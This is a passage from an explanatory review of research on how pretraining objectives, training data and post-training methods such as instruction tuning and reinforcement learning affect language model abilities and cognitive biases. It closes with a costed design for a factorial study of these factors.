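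The ranking of the two objectives reversed with repeated passes over the same 100 million distinct tokens. After one pass, the next-token model was far ahead, with a loss of 7.07 compared with 10.65 for diffusion. Next-token training reached its best loss, 3.71, at 50 passes and then began to overfit, so its predictions for new text got worse. Diffusion reached 3.55 at 500 passes without overfitting, and its real lead may be larger because 3.55 is an upper limit on its loss. The best diffusion model also scored higher on eight of nine benchmarks, although several scores were close to chance.

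This comparison uses the same text for both objectives but more compute for diffusion, which needed ten times as many passes. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the compute diffusion needs to catch up grows with the number of distinct tokens to the power 2.174. Ten times as much text would require about 150 times as much compute, so the reversal matters mainly when text is scarce, as it is in BabyLM.

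Researchers disagree about the cause. Prabhudesai and colleagues think that diffusion benefits from predicting the tokens in many different orders. When they trained next-token models on text in 16 different orders, the loss came close to that of diffusion, while randomly hiding parts of the input didn't help. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) instead attributes the advantage mainly to token dropout, the random removal of tokens from the input. It finds that next-token models trained with dropout and weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, can match or beat diffusion. If that is right, the reversal occurred largely because the two objectives weren't tuned equally. Testing this would require searching the same range of dropout and weight decay settings for both.

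In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models, with 19 million to 2.1 billion parameters, on text that each model saw only once. The table gives the compute diffusion needed to reach a given loss, as a multiple of what next-token training needed.

| Diffusion model | Scoring | Compute multiple |
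|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | Upper limit | 17.8 |
| Whole text at once | Exact | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | Exact | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, encoder-decoder | Exact | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 4, encoder-decoder | Exact | 3.0 |

The change in scoring method alone accounts for the drop from 17.8 to 12.8. The upper limit averages over random orders of filling in the blanks, while the exact score uses the order in which the model generates text. A block model generates its blocks from left to right but can fill in each block in any order. One-token blocks would make this next-token prediction, so smaller blocks close the gap partly by making the two objectives more alike.

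The 2026 study used one seed and one learning-rate setting, so it doesn't meet the condition of equal tuning either. Its results for "diffusion" vary widely, which is a good reason to report the exact design and scoring method instead of a single ratio. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which compares one model of each type trained on the same data with the same compute, says controlled comparisons remain scarce.

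### Embers of autoregression

Psychologists and computer scientists have also tried to infer the objective's effect from the errors of trained models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that a system's strengths and weaknesses reflect the problem it developed to solve. For a language model, this problem is predicting the next word of internet text (autoregression). They therefore expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. They also expected the probability of the input to matter, but less.

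The argument about answers uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

p(input | output) × p(output)

In a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, only one output fits the input, so p(output) shouldn't matter. But it can matter if a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, because the model then gives other outputs some probability. GPT-4 decoded one sentence as beginning "Sorry, Annabeth" when the correct text was "Sorry, Annathon". If the code favoured "Annathon" by 5 to 1, but "Annabeth" were 20 times as common in ordinary text (invented numbers), the wrong name would be 4 times as probable as the right one.

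McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was probable and 53% when it was improbable. It scored 42% on translating into Pig Latin and 23% on a rarer variant. The researchers claim only that some cases are harder for these models, not that the models can't learn them.

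These results are good evidence that probability affects the answers, but they don't isolate the effect of the objective. Task frequency is a property of the training data. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2, so a masked or diffusion model trained on the same pages would also have seen more examples of it. Those objectives also train a network to learn which sentences are probable. McCoy and colleagues didn't test a model with a different pretraining objective, and both of their models had been instruction-tuned.

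Their list of likely weaknesses includes being unable to change text already written, which seems more specific to next-token models. Even this weakness may not separate the objectives. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, plain masked diffusion can't revise a word once it has filled it in, unless developers add a way to hide words again.

The same group then tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that o1 did far better on rare tasks than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Accuracy near the maximum hid some of the remaining effects. o1 sorted ordinary word lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse order, but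 when every word began with "i", it did better in alphabetical order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either first or second letters, but used far more reasoning tokens for second letters, the rarer version.

So rewarding a model for correct answers after pretraining doesn't necessarily remove its sensitivity to probability. The test can't show how much the reward reduced this sensitivity, because OpenAI hasn't published how o1's data and size differ from GPT-4's. It also can't show whether the remaining sensitivity comes from next-token pretraining. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it could arise either while the model generates text or when it chooses between lines of reasoning. A better way to test the original argument would be to train matched models with different objectives on the same text, then compare how much their accuracy falls when the correct answer is improbable.

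### Using matched pairs for psychological tests

The controlled comparisons of objectives measured loss, grammar, classification, retrieval and question answering. None used false-belief stories, trick questions or reading times. The closest to such a test is a small study of gender bias by Weller and colleagues, in which encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than decoders did. They had the encoders fill in a blank but chose the decoders' answers by comparing whole sentences, so the scoring method may explain some of the difference.

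Ettin would allow a first psychological study without any new training. It includes a model for each combination of two objectives and six sizes, and Weller and colleagues released the training text and more than 200 checkpoints. False-belief passages would probably be too hard for models this small. Reading times are more promising, but the researcher would have to cut off each sentence after the word being predicted so that the encoder couldn't use words the reader hadn't reached yet.

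## Separating pretraining from later training

The models that most people use, and that psychologists usually test, have gone through post-training as well as pretraining. CogBench linked training on human feedback to better metacognition, while the regression on 41 open models found no significant effect of instruction tuning on false-belief accuracy. Such comparisons can't show how much of a model's behaviour was already there after pretraining, or whether the later training worked through its objective or its data.

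### Three kinds of post-training

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. It keeps the next-token loss from pretraining but usually computes it only on the response tokens, so the main change is in the data.

Training from human feedback also changes the objective. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every response a score r. They usually fit the scores so that the probability of people preferring response A to response B is

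1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, people should prefer A 73% of the time. The language model then writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 partly because a program can check the answers to many reasoning problems. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, reinforcement learning on checkable answers keeps the objective used with human feedback but replaces the reward model. The reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

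In a common version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model answers each problem several times. Training then compares the answers using

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

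| Method | Text the model learns from | What training maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Responses prepared in advance | Probability of the next token |
| Human feedback | The model's own responses | Score from a reward model |
| Checkable answers | The model's own responses | Score from a program |

### The same problems under another objective

Suppose a base model solves 10% of a set of mathematics problems, and 25% after reinforcement learning. The gain could come from the rewards, from practice on thousands of mathematics problems, or from both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that practice alone can raise scores a lot. To measure the effect of the objective, a researcher needs a control model trained on the same problems with a different objective.

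Rejection fine-tuning is a close but imperfect match for reinforcement learning. The model answers each problem many times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest with the next-token loss. Both methods use the same problems and checking program, but the models they train write different answers once training has changed them, and only reinforcement learning uses the wrong answers.

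Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used this control in an artificial world of symbols. One rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another might let it replace "bc" with "a". They pretrained a network on chains of single replacements, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one replacement at a time would exceed that limit, so the model needed valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

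Across three seeds, rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving and did much better on the hardest problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules, and they found that both methods produced shortcuts but that many more of the shortcuts from rejection fine-tuning were invalid.

Their explanation is that a correct answer can contain a bad step. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the whole answer, including the bad step. GRPO also makes that step more likely when the final answer is correct, but less likely when it appears in a failed answer to the same problem. Steps that appear more often in failed answers than in correct ones therefore become rarer.

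Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a similar contrast in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Their models had already learned to apply single functions to strings of text. After reinforcement learning, the models could combine functions in ways they had not seen, including in chains longer than any in training. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability. The objective seems to matter in both experiments, although both use artificial tasks with fixed rules.

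### Cross-tuning

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), a study of cognitive biases, has the best design so far for testing whether a behaviour comes from pretraining or later training. It used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model on both datasets, which they call cross-tuning, and ran each combination with three seeds, producing 12 models.

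They then measured 32 biases. In a test of anchoring, the neutral prompt asks a manager what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The other prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If a model answers 50% to the neutral prompt and 60% to the other (invented numbers), its score is the difference divided by the larger answer, 10/60, or about 0.17. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model's answer shifted in the opposite direction to the one expected in people.

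Across the three seeds, T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 on a measure of favouring members of its own group, although its accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, was 51% every time. A study with only one seed could have reported either a strong bias or none.

One pair of results shows what the design can reveal. These are the average scores on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable:

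| | Tuned on Flan | Tuned on Tulu-2 |
|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| OLMo-7B | −0.23 | −0.20 |

Changing the pretrained model moves the score by about 0.3, while changing the instruction data moves it by 0.02 or 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues had chosen this bias because the original tuned versions of the two models differed on it, so it isn't typical. To compare the models on all 32 biases at once, they treated each model's scores as a bias vector, a point in 32-dimensional space, and checked which models were close together.

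The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The model's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score of the grouping is the average over all models. It is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
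|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same instruction data. Pretraining clearly mattered more, but its score of 0.104 is still low, and the two groups overlap a lot. When Itzhak and colleagues scored scenarios individually instead of averaging them for each bias, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data. Both groupings were statistically significant in that analysis.

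### What cross-tuning leaves open

"Pretraining" in this experiment covers every difference between the two starting models:

| | OLMo-7B | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining objective | Next-token prediction | Span corruption |
| Architecture | Decoder | Encoder-decoder |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 11 billion |
| Main corpus | Web pages, code, books and papers | Web pages |

Any of these could have produced the different biases. The result traces the cause to pretraining but doesn't identify the factor. The three seeds don't help identify it because they repeat only the fine-tuning, which leaves a sample of two models for the effect of pretraining.

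Itzhak and colleagues also analysed six models that others had made by tuning Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, on Tulu-2 or on conversations from ShareGPT. The models clustered more by pretrained model (silhouette score 0.096) than by instruction data (0.014). Llama 2 and Mistral are both next-token decoders of nearly the same size, so models can differ in this way without a difference in objective or size. That makes the pretraining corpus a more likely cause, but the developers also made different choices about architecture and training. With only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, even a perfect split would have a one in ten chance of arising at random.

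The relative importance of two factors also depends on how much each one varies. OLMo and T5 are very different models. If the two base models had been similar and the two instruction datasets had encouraged opposite choices, the instruction data might have mattered more.

The tuning method may also have made pretraining look more influential than it is. To save compute, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their T5 models tuned on Flan scored 0.10 on the measure of belief bias in the table above, while the original, fully tuned version scored 0.50. The Llama 2 and Mistral models were fully fine-tuned and showed the same overall pattern, which weakens this objection.

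### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (2024), an earlier study by Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, found that instruction-tuned models often show stronger biases than their base models. This does not necessarily contradict the conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining, because the earlier study compared models with and without instruction tuning, while the cross-tuning study compared two kinds of instruction tuning and had no untuned models among its 12.

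The 2025 paper by Itzhak and colleagues also contains some scores for the base models, and these show how both findings can hold:

| | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models had almost no belief bias, so instruction tuning made a large difference. On valid arguments, however, it pushed the two models in opposite directions, an interaction in which the effect of later training depends on pretraining. The experiment therefore shows only that it mattered less which of the two datasets a model received, not that instruction tuning has little effect on biases. To measure both effects, a cross-tuning study should include the untuned models as a third column,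 scored the same way.

### Why the same training helped one family more

Pretraining can also determine how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave identical reinforcement learning to Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two base models of similar size. The task was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similar, low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of problems and Llama 30%.

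Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, which rarely showed them. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that appears in successful answers, so it can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never does it.

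This is only a correlation between two model families. To test whether the habits were the cause, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Two controls make the causal explanation convincing. Examples of the same length with placeholder tokens in place of reasoning left Llama at about 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as those with correct answers, so Llama had not simply learned solutions to the game.

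They then used training data that didn't depend on Countdown. They selected two sets of documents from a collection of mathematical web pages, one containing the habits and one mostly lacking them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets in the same format of question, thought and answer, with 8.3 million tokens in each. Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after further pretraining on the second.

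This experiment changes the data while keeping model size, the amount of added text and the later objective fixed, so it is good evidence that the content of earlier training can determine whether a later change of objective works. But the two sets of documents may have differed in other ways, such as subject or difficulty, and the result comes from one game and one pair of small models. It also doesn't prove that the original gap between Qwen and Llama came from these habits in their pretraining text, because a gap can be closed by adding something whose absence didn't cause it.

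### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model already does, a base model should be able to solve the same problems, just less often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a pass@1 of 1% on it but a pass@256 of 92%, because

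1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ = 0.92

They compared several base models with versions trained on checkable answers. The trained versions were better with one try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with many. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
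| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning and may narrow the range of problems it can solve.

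A base model with hundreds of tries may sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for five of six problems. They also found the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass all the tests.

They compare reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a small model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model at every k. But it also had different training data, including the stronger model's reasoning, so this result doesn't show that the next-token objective is better at teaching new abilities.

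The replies have mostly used longer training or different tasks. *ProRL* reports that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies that base models don't reach even with extensive sampling. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, by improving the small steps that a longer solution needs. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved individual mathematical skills, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

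Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. These replacements made up about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

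The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning, which fits the view of Yue and colleagues. But each replacement changes everything the base model writes afterwards, and the method needs the trained model to supply the right token every time. When the researchers used the base model's most probable token at the same places instead, accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% with the trained model's tokens. Most of the skill may already be in the base model, but that wouldn't mean the trained model's choices are trivial.

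### An experiment that controls every stage

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers don't know what the base models saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by generating all the training text themselves. Each problem in the text describes a network of quantities, such as the numbers of animals in different parts of a zoo, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. The same network can be reworded as a problem about teachers in schools. An answer counts as correct only if every step and the final result are right.

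They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too hard didn't give such gains.

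The formula for GRPO helps explain this. Very easy problems produce groups of answers that are all correct and very hard ones produce groups that are all wrong, so the model learns little from either. Problems it occasionally solves give it both correct and wrong answers to compare.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of pretraining text that used a second setting. This text included only the setting's simplest problems, with two operations. When the share was 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to that setting. When it was 1%, the skill carried over even to problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. As in the work of Gandhi and colleagues, the effect of the later objective depended on the earlier data, and here the amount of exposure was known.

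The study also includes a control of the kind described above. Some models had mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, which used the next-token loss on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the same range of difficulty as the reinforcement learning. At what the researchers treated as equal compute, mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems in that range. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, a larger share of reinforcement learning was better, and combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Compute may not have been closely matched, because the researchers' formula, with the figures in the main text, gives about 2.1 billion tokens for the run with only reinforcement learning and 1 billion for the run with only mid-training.

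The two views of reinforcement learning are therefore compatible in this artificial world, because which one is right depends on how the new problems relate to the old ones. Nobody knows whether the thresholds would be similar in a large model trained on ordinary text. A figure such as 1% probably depends on the total amount of text and on how much the two settings have in common.

### What result would separate the two views

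*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes comparing a trained model with its base model, giving both the same large number of tries. If the trained model solves problems that the base model can't, training has extended its abilities. If only pass@1 (the success rate on a single try) improves, training has mainly made solutions the base model could already produce more likely.

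This test is sensible, but it can't settle the matter alone. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a complete solution is about one in a million, so it would almost certainly fail in 1,024 tries. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%. The trained model has crossed the boundary, but training has only made it more reliable at steps it could already do. Some people would call this a new ability and others wouldn't, and changing k wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

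The symbol experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues is more informative because it shows how the model solved each problem. On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 tries, while the trained model often succeeded within 16. Part of this gap is due to the 256-token limit, which was too short for the base model's usual step-by-step solutions. But the trained model also used valid shortcuts that were absent from the pretraining text, and reused them on new problems. The researchers found a similar result for simplifying logical circuits with Qwen3-4B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, and the shortcuts carried over to a type of pattern that training had never required.

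Strong evidence for a new ability would therefore combine several results. The base model should still fail after many tries, each with enough tokens to write out its usual solution. The trained model should solve new problems in a few tries, using valid steps that follow a procedure the base model doesn't use. If the claim is that the reward objective made the difference, a control model trained on the same problems with the next-token loss should fail to learn that procedure. If the base model occasionally produces the same procedure, and the control learns to use it as reliably as the trained model does, the better conclusion is that training brought out an ability the base model already had.

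Pass@k is useless for many psychological tests because they have so few possible answers. On a false-belief passage with two possible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. A researcher can instead compare the log-odds of the two answers in the base model, the trained model and the control. If the base model's log-odds already shift in the right direction when what the character saw changes, but its accuracy doesn't show this because the model is biased towards one location, later training may only have removed the bias.

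## Designing and costing a study of all three factors

The experiments described so far changed one or two factors at a time. Simple arithmetic shows what a factorial study of all three would cost and how small an effect it could detect.

### A design with 108 runs

A study could compare next-token prediction, masked prediction and an even mix of the two. All three objectives can use the same architecture, so the number of parameters need not change with the objective, although the attention pattern and the number of scored tokens still differ. The models would have 150 million, 400 million or 1 billion parameters. The four corpora would be web pages alone, web pages with 20% fiction, web pages with 20% code, and web pages with 20% of each. Fiction and code would replace web pages, so all four corpora would be the same size. Three seeds for each of the 36 combinations would require 108 training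 runs.

If each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues found best for a fixed amount of compute, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. The hours are for an Nvidia H100 chip running at an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical peak.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations per run | Hours per run | Hours for 36 runs |
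|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 3 billion | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 | 68 |
| 400 million | 8 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 13 | 480 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 | 3,000 |

The study would take about 5.1 × 10²¹ operations, or some 3,500 hours on one H100. A machine with eight H100s would finish in under three weeks. The largest models use 85% of the compute, and leaving out the smallest ones would save only 2%.

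In this version, the larger models are also trained on more text. Training every model on 20 billion tokens removes this confound and takes only 31% more compute (about 4,650 hours), because the 1B models already account for most of the compute. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of size should do this. The estimates below don't include this extra training.

### How far the estimate can be wrong

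The formula 6ND leaves out some of the computation, such as comparing each token with earlier ones. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, reports a full count of 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, only 7% less. The error can be larger for small models, especially if N excludes the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a network 768 units wide, the output table has 38 million parameters, a quarter as many as the rest of a 150M model.

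Chips also spend time waiting, restarting and running tests. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models with up to 1 billion parameters and reports using about 820,000 H100 hours. At the speed assumed here, the formula gives roughly 60,000 hours for those runs. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but small models often use a large chip inefficiently, and the total may include failed runs. With the same overhead, the 108 runs would need about 47,000 hours instead of 3,500. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is about $140,000 instead of $11,000. Timing one short run at each size before asking for funding would show which figure is closer.

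### What the affordable models can't do

The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is one of the few open models that were clearly sensitive to what a character knows in the false-belief passages. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, report that it trained on 5 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining and 5.6 trillion in all. The lower figure is the right one here because Rivière and colleagues saw the model's false-belief scores rise before the main stage ended.

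One such run takes 6 × 13 billion × 5 trillion, or 3.9 × 10²³ operations. Training only at this size, with the same three objectives, four corpora and three seeds, would take 36 runs and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly 10 million H100 hours, about 2,700 times as much as all 108 small runs. Walsh and colleagues trained partly on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would need about 13 months to complete the 36 runs. This estimate is probably a bit low, because Walsh and colleagues logged 257 megawatt-hours for the chips that pretrained the 13B model. At 700 watts per chip, that is 367,000 hours, while the formula gives 271,000.

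The affordable models may therefore score near chance or zero on the abilities the study is about. The 1B version of OLMo 2 trained on 4 trillion tokens, 200 times as many as the largest models in the 108-run design, and still performed at chance on the false-belief passages. It scored 26.9% on the exam questions of MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 3.3% on the school mathematics of GSM8K. Developers improve small models by training them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists 9 trillion training tokens for the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, a single run that took ten times as much compute as the whole 108-run study.

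Lack of ability only partly explains this floor. After training on 50 billion more tokens of selected text, including instructions and mathematics problems, the 1B OLMo 2 model scored 44.3% on MMLU and 43.8% on GSM8K. This added little more than 1% to its total training. The new text included GSM8K's training questions, so part of the gain must come from practice for the test, as in the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

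A sensible precaution is to train one 1B model first, on the most promising corpus, and test it. This takes 83 of the 3,500 hours. If the model scores at chance on the main outcome, the other 107 runs would probably give chance scores too, and the researcher should change the test or the model sizes before going on.

### How much the seed matters

Two runs that differ only in their random seed get different scores. Magnusson and colleagues trained three 1B models on each of 25 corpora and found that the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points on most tasks for some corpora. Psychological tests may be noisier, since they often have fewer items. In the cross-tuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, cognitive bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did.

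If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and a comparison adds and subtracts the averages of k groups, each with n runs, its standard error is

σ × √(k/n)

With σ = 2, the design gives these results. The last column is the effect that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level, about 2.8 standard errors.

| Comparison | Groups | Runs in each | Standard error | Detectable effect |
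|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two single combinations | 2 | 3 | 1.63 | 4.6 points |
| Two corpora, averaged over objectives and sizes | 2 | 27 | 0.54 | 1.5 points |
| Whether the gap between two corpora changes from one size to another | 4 | 9 | 1.33 | 3.7 points |
| Whether that change differs between two objectives | 8 | 3 | 3.27 | 9.1 points |

The second row shows the advantage of a factorial design. Each corpus appears in 27 runs, and every run helps to estimate the effects of corpus, size and objective. Three separate studies of one factor each would need many more runs for the same precision.

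Interactions are much harder to measure. Estimating the interaction in the third row as precisely as the average effect in the second would take six times as many runs, 648 in all. Average effects can't substitute for interactions. If fiction raises a score by 3 points in the 1B models but leaves the two smaller sizes at chance, the average effect over the three sizes is 1 point. That is not the effect at any size, and it is too small for the study to detect reliably.

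More seeds reduce only the noise from training. An effect measured precisely on the 12 false-belief stories may still be absent on other stories. Similarly, if all 27 runs with fiction use the same novels, the study measures the effect of those novels rather than fiction in general, so it is better to draw a new sample of each kind of text for every seed.

### What ten seeds look like

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained five of the Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. With the original runs, this makes ten runs at each size. Larger models did consistently better on the tasks that were not too hard, and the average scores of most seeds were close together. All five sizes were at chance on four of the eight benchmarks, including the harder half of the science questions in ARC.

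Similar averages hid many different answers. The researchers compared the choices of two runs using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On a test with four options, all chosen equally often, the two runs would then give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Conclusions about single items, such as "the model fails when the bag is transparent", are therefore much less reliable than conclusions about averages.

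In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, the loss suddenly jumped during training and the final scores were well below those of the other eight. If one run in five fails like this, a combination of objective, size and data trained with three seeds has about an even chance of including at least one failure. Statistics of the parameters were unusual long before the scores fell, but the researchers could not use them to stop bad runs early, because reliably predicting the final score required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

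All 50 runs are public, and so are extra runs at 160 million parameters that vary only the starting weights or only the data order. A researcher can run the planned test on them and estimate σ before training anything, provided the test is easy enough for models this small.

### When runs fall into two groups

The standard error formula works well if scores cluster around one average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that scores can instead split into two groups. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. The smallest networks all failed. From a certain size upwards, some runs did well and others did badly, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher with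 one run per size could therefore see a sudden leap or a fairly smooth rise, depending on the seed.

Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in each answer, and the runs still split into two groups. This bears on the dispute over emergent abilities because it shows that all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation for the split.

The corpus can also change how likely a network is to learn the correct rule. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, as in the experiment Warstadt described, where a network could learn either the correct rule or a wrong one. They varied the share of sentences whose structure favoured the correct rule, using 80 seeds for each share. When the share was 10%, some runs scored 0% and others 80 to 100%. Even when it was 100%, some runs learned the wrong rule. At a share of 90%, the three-layer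 networks' scores formed a single group around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and a few scored 0%.

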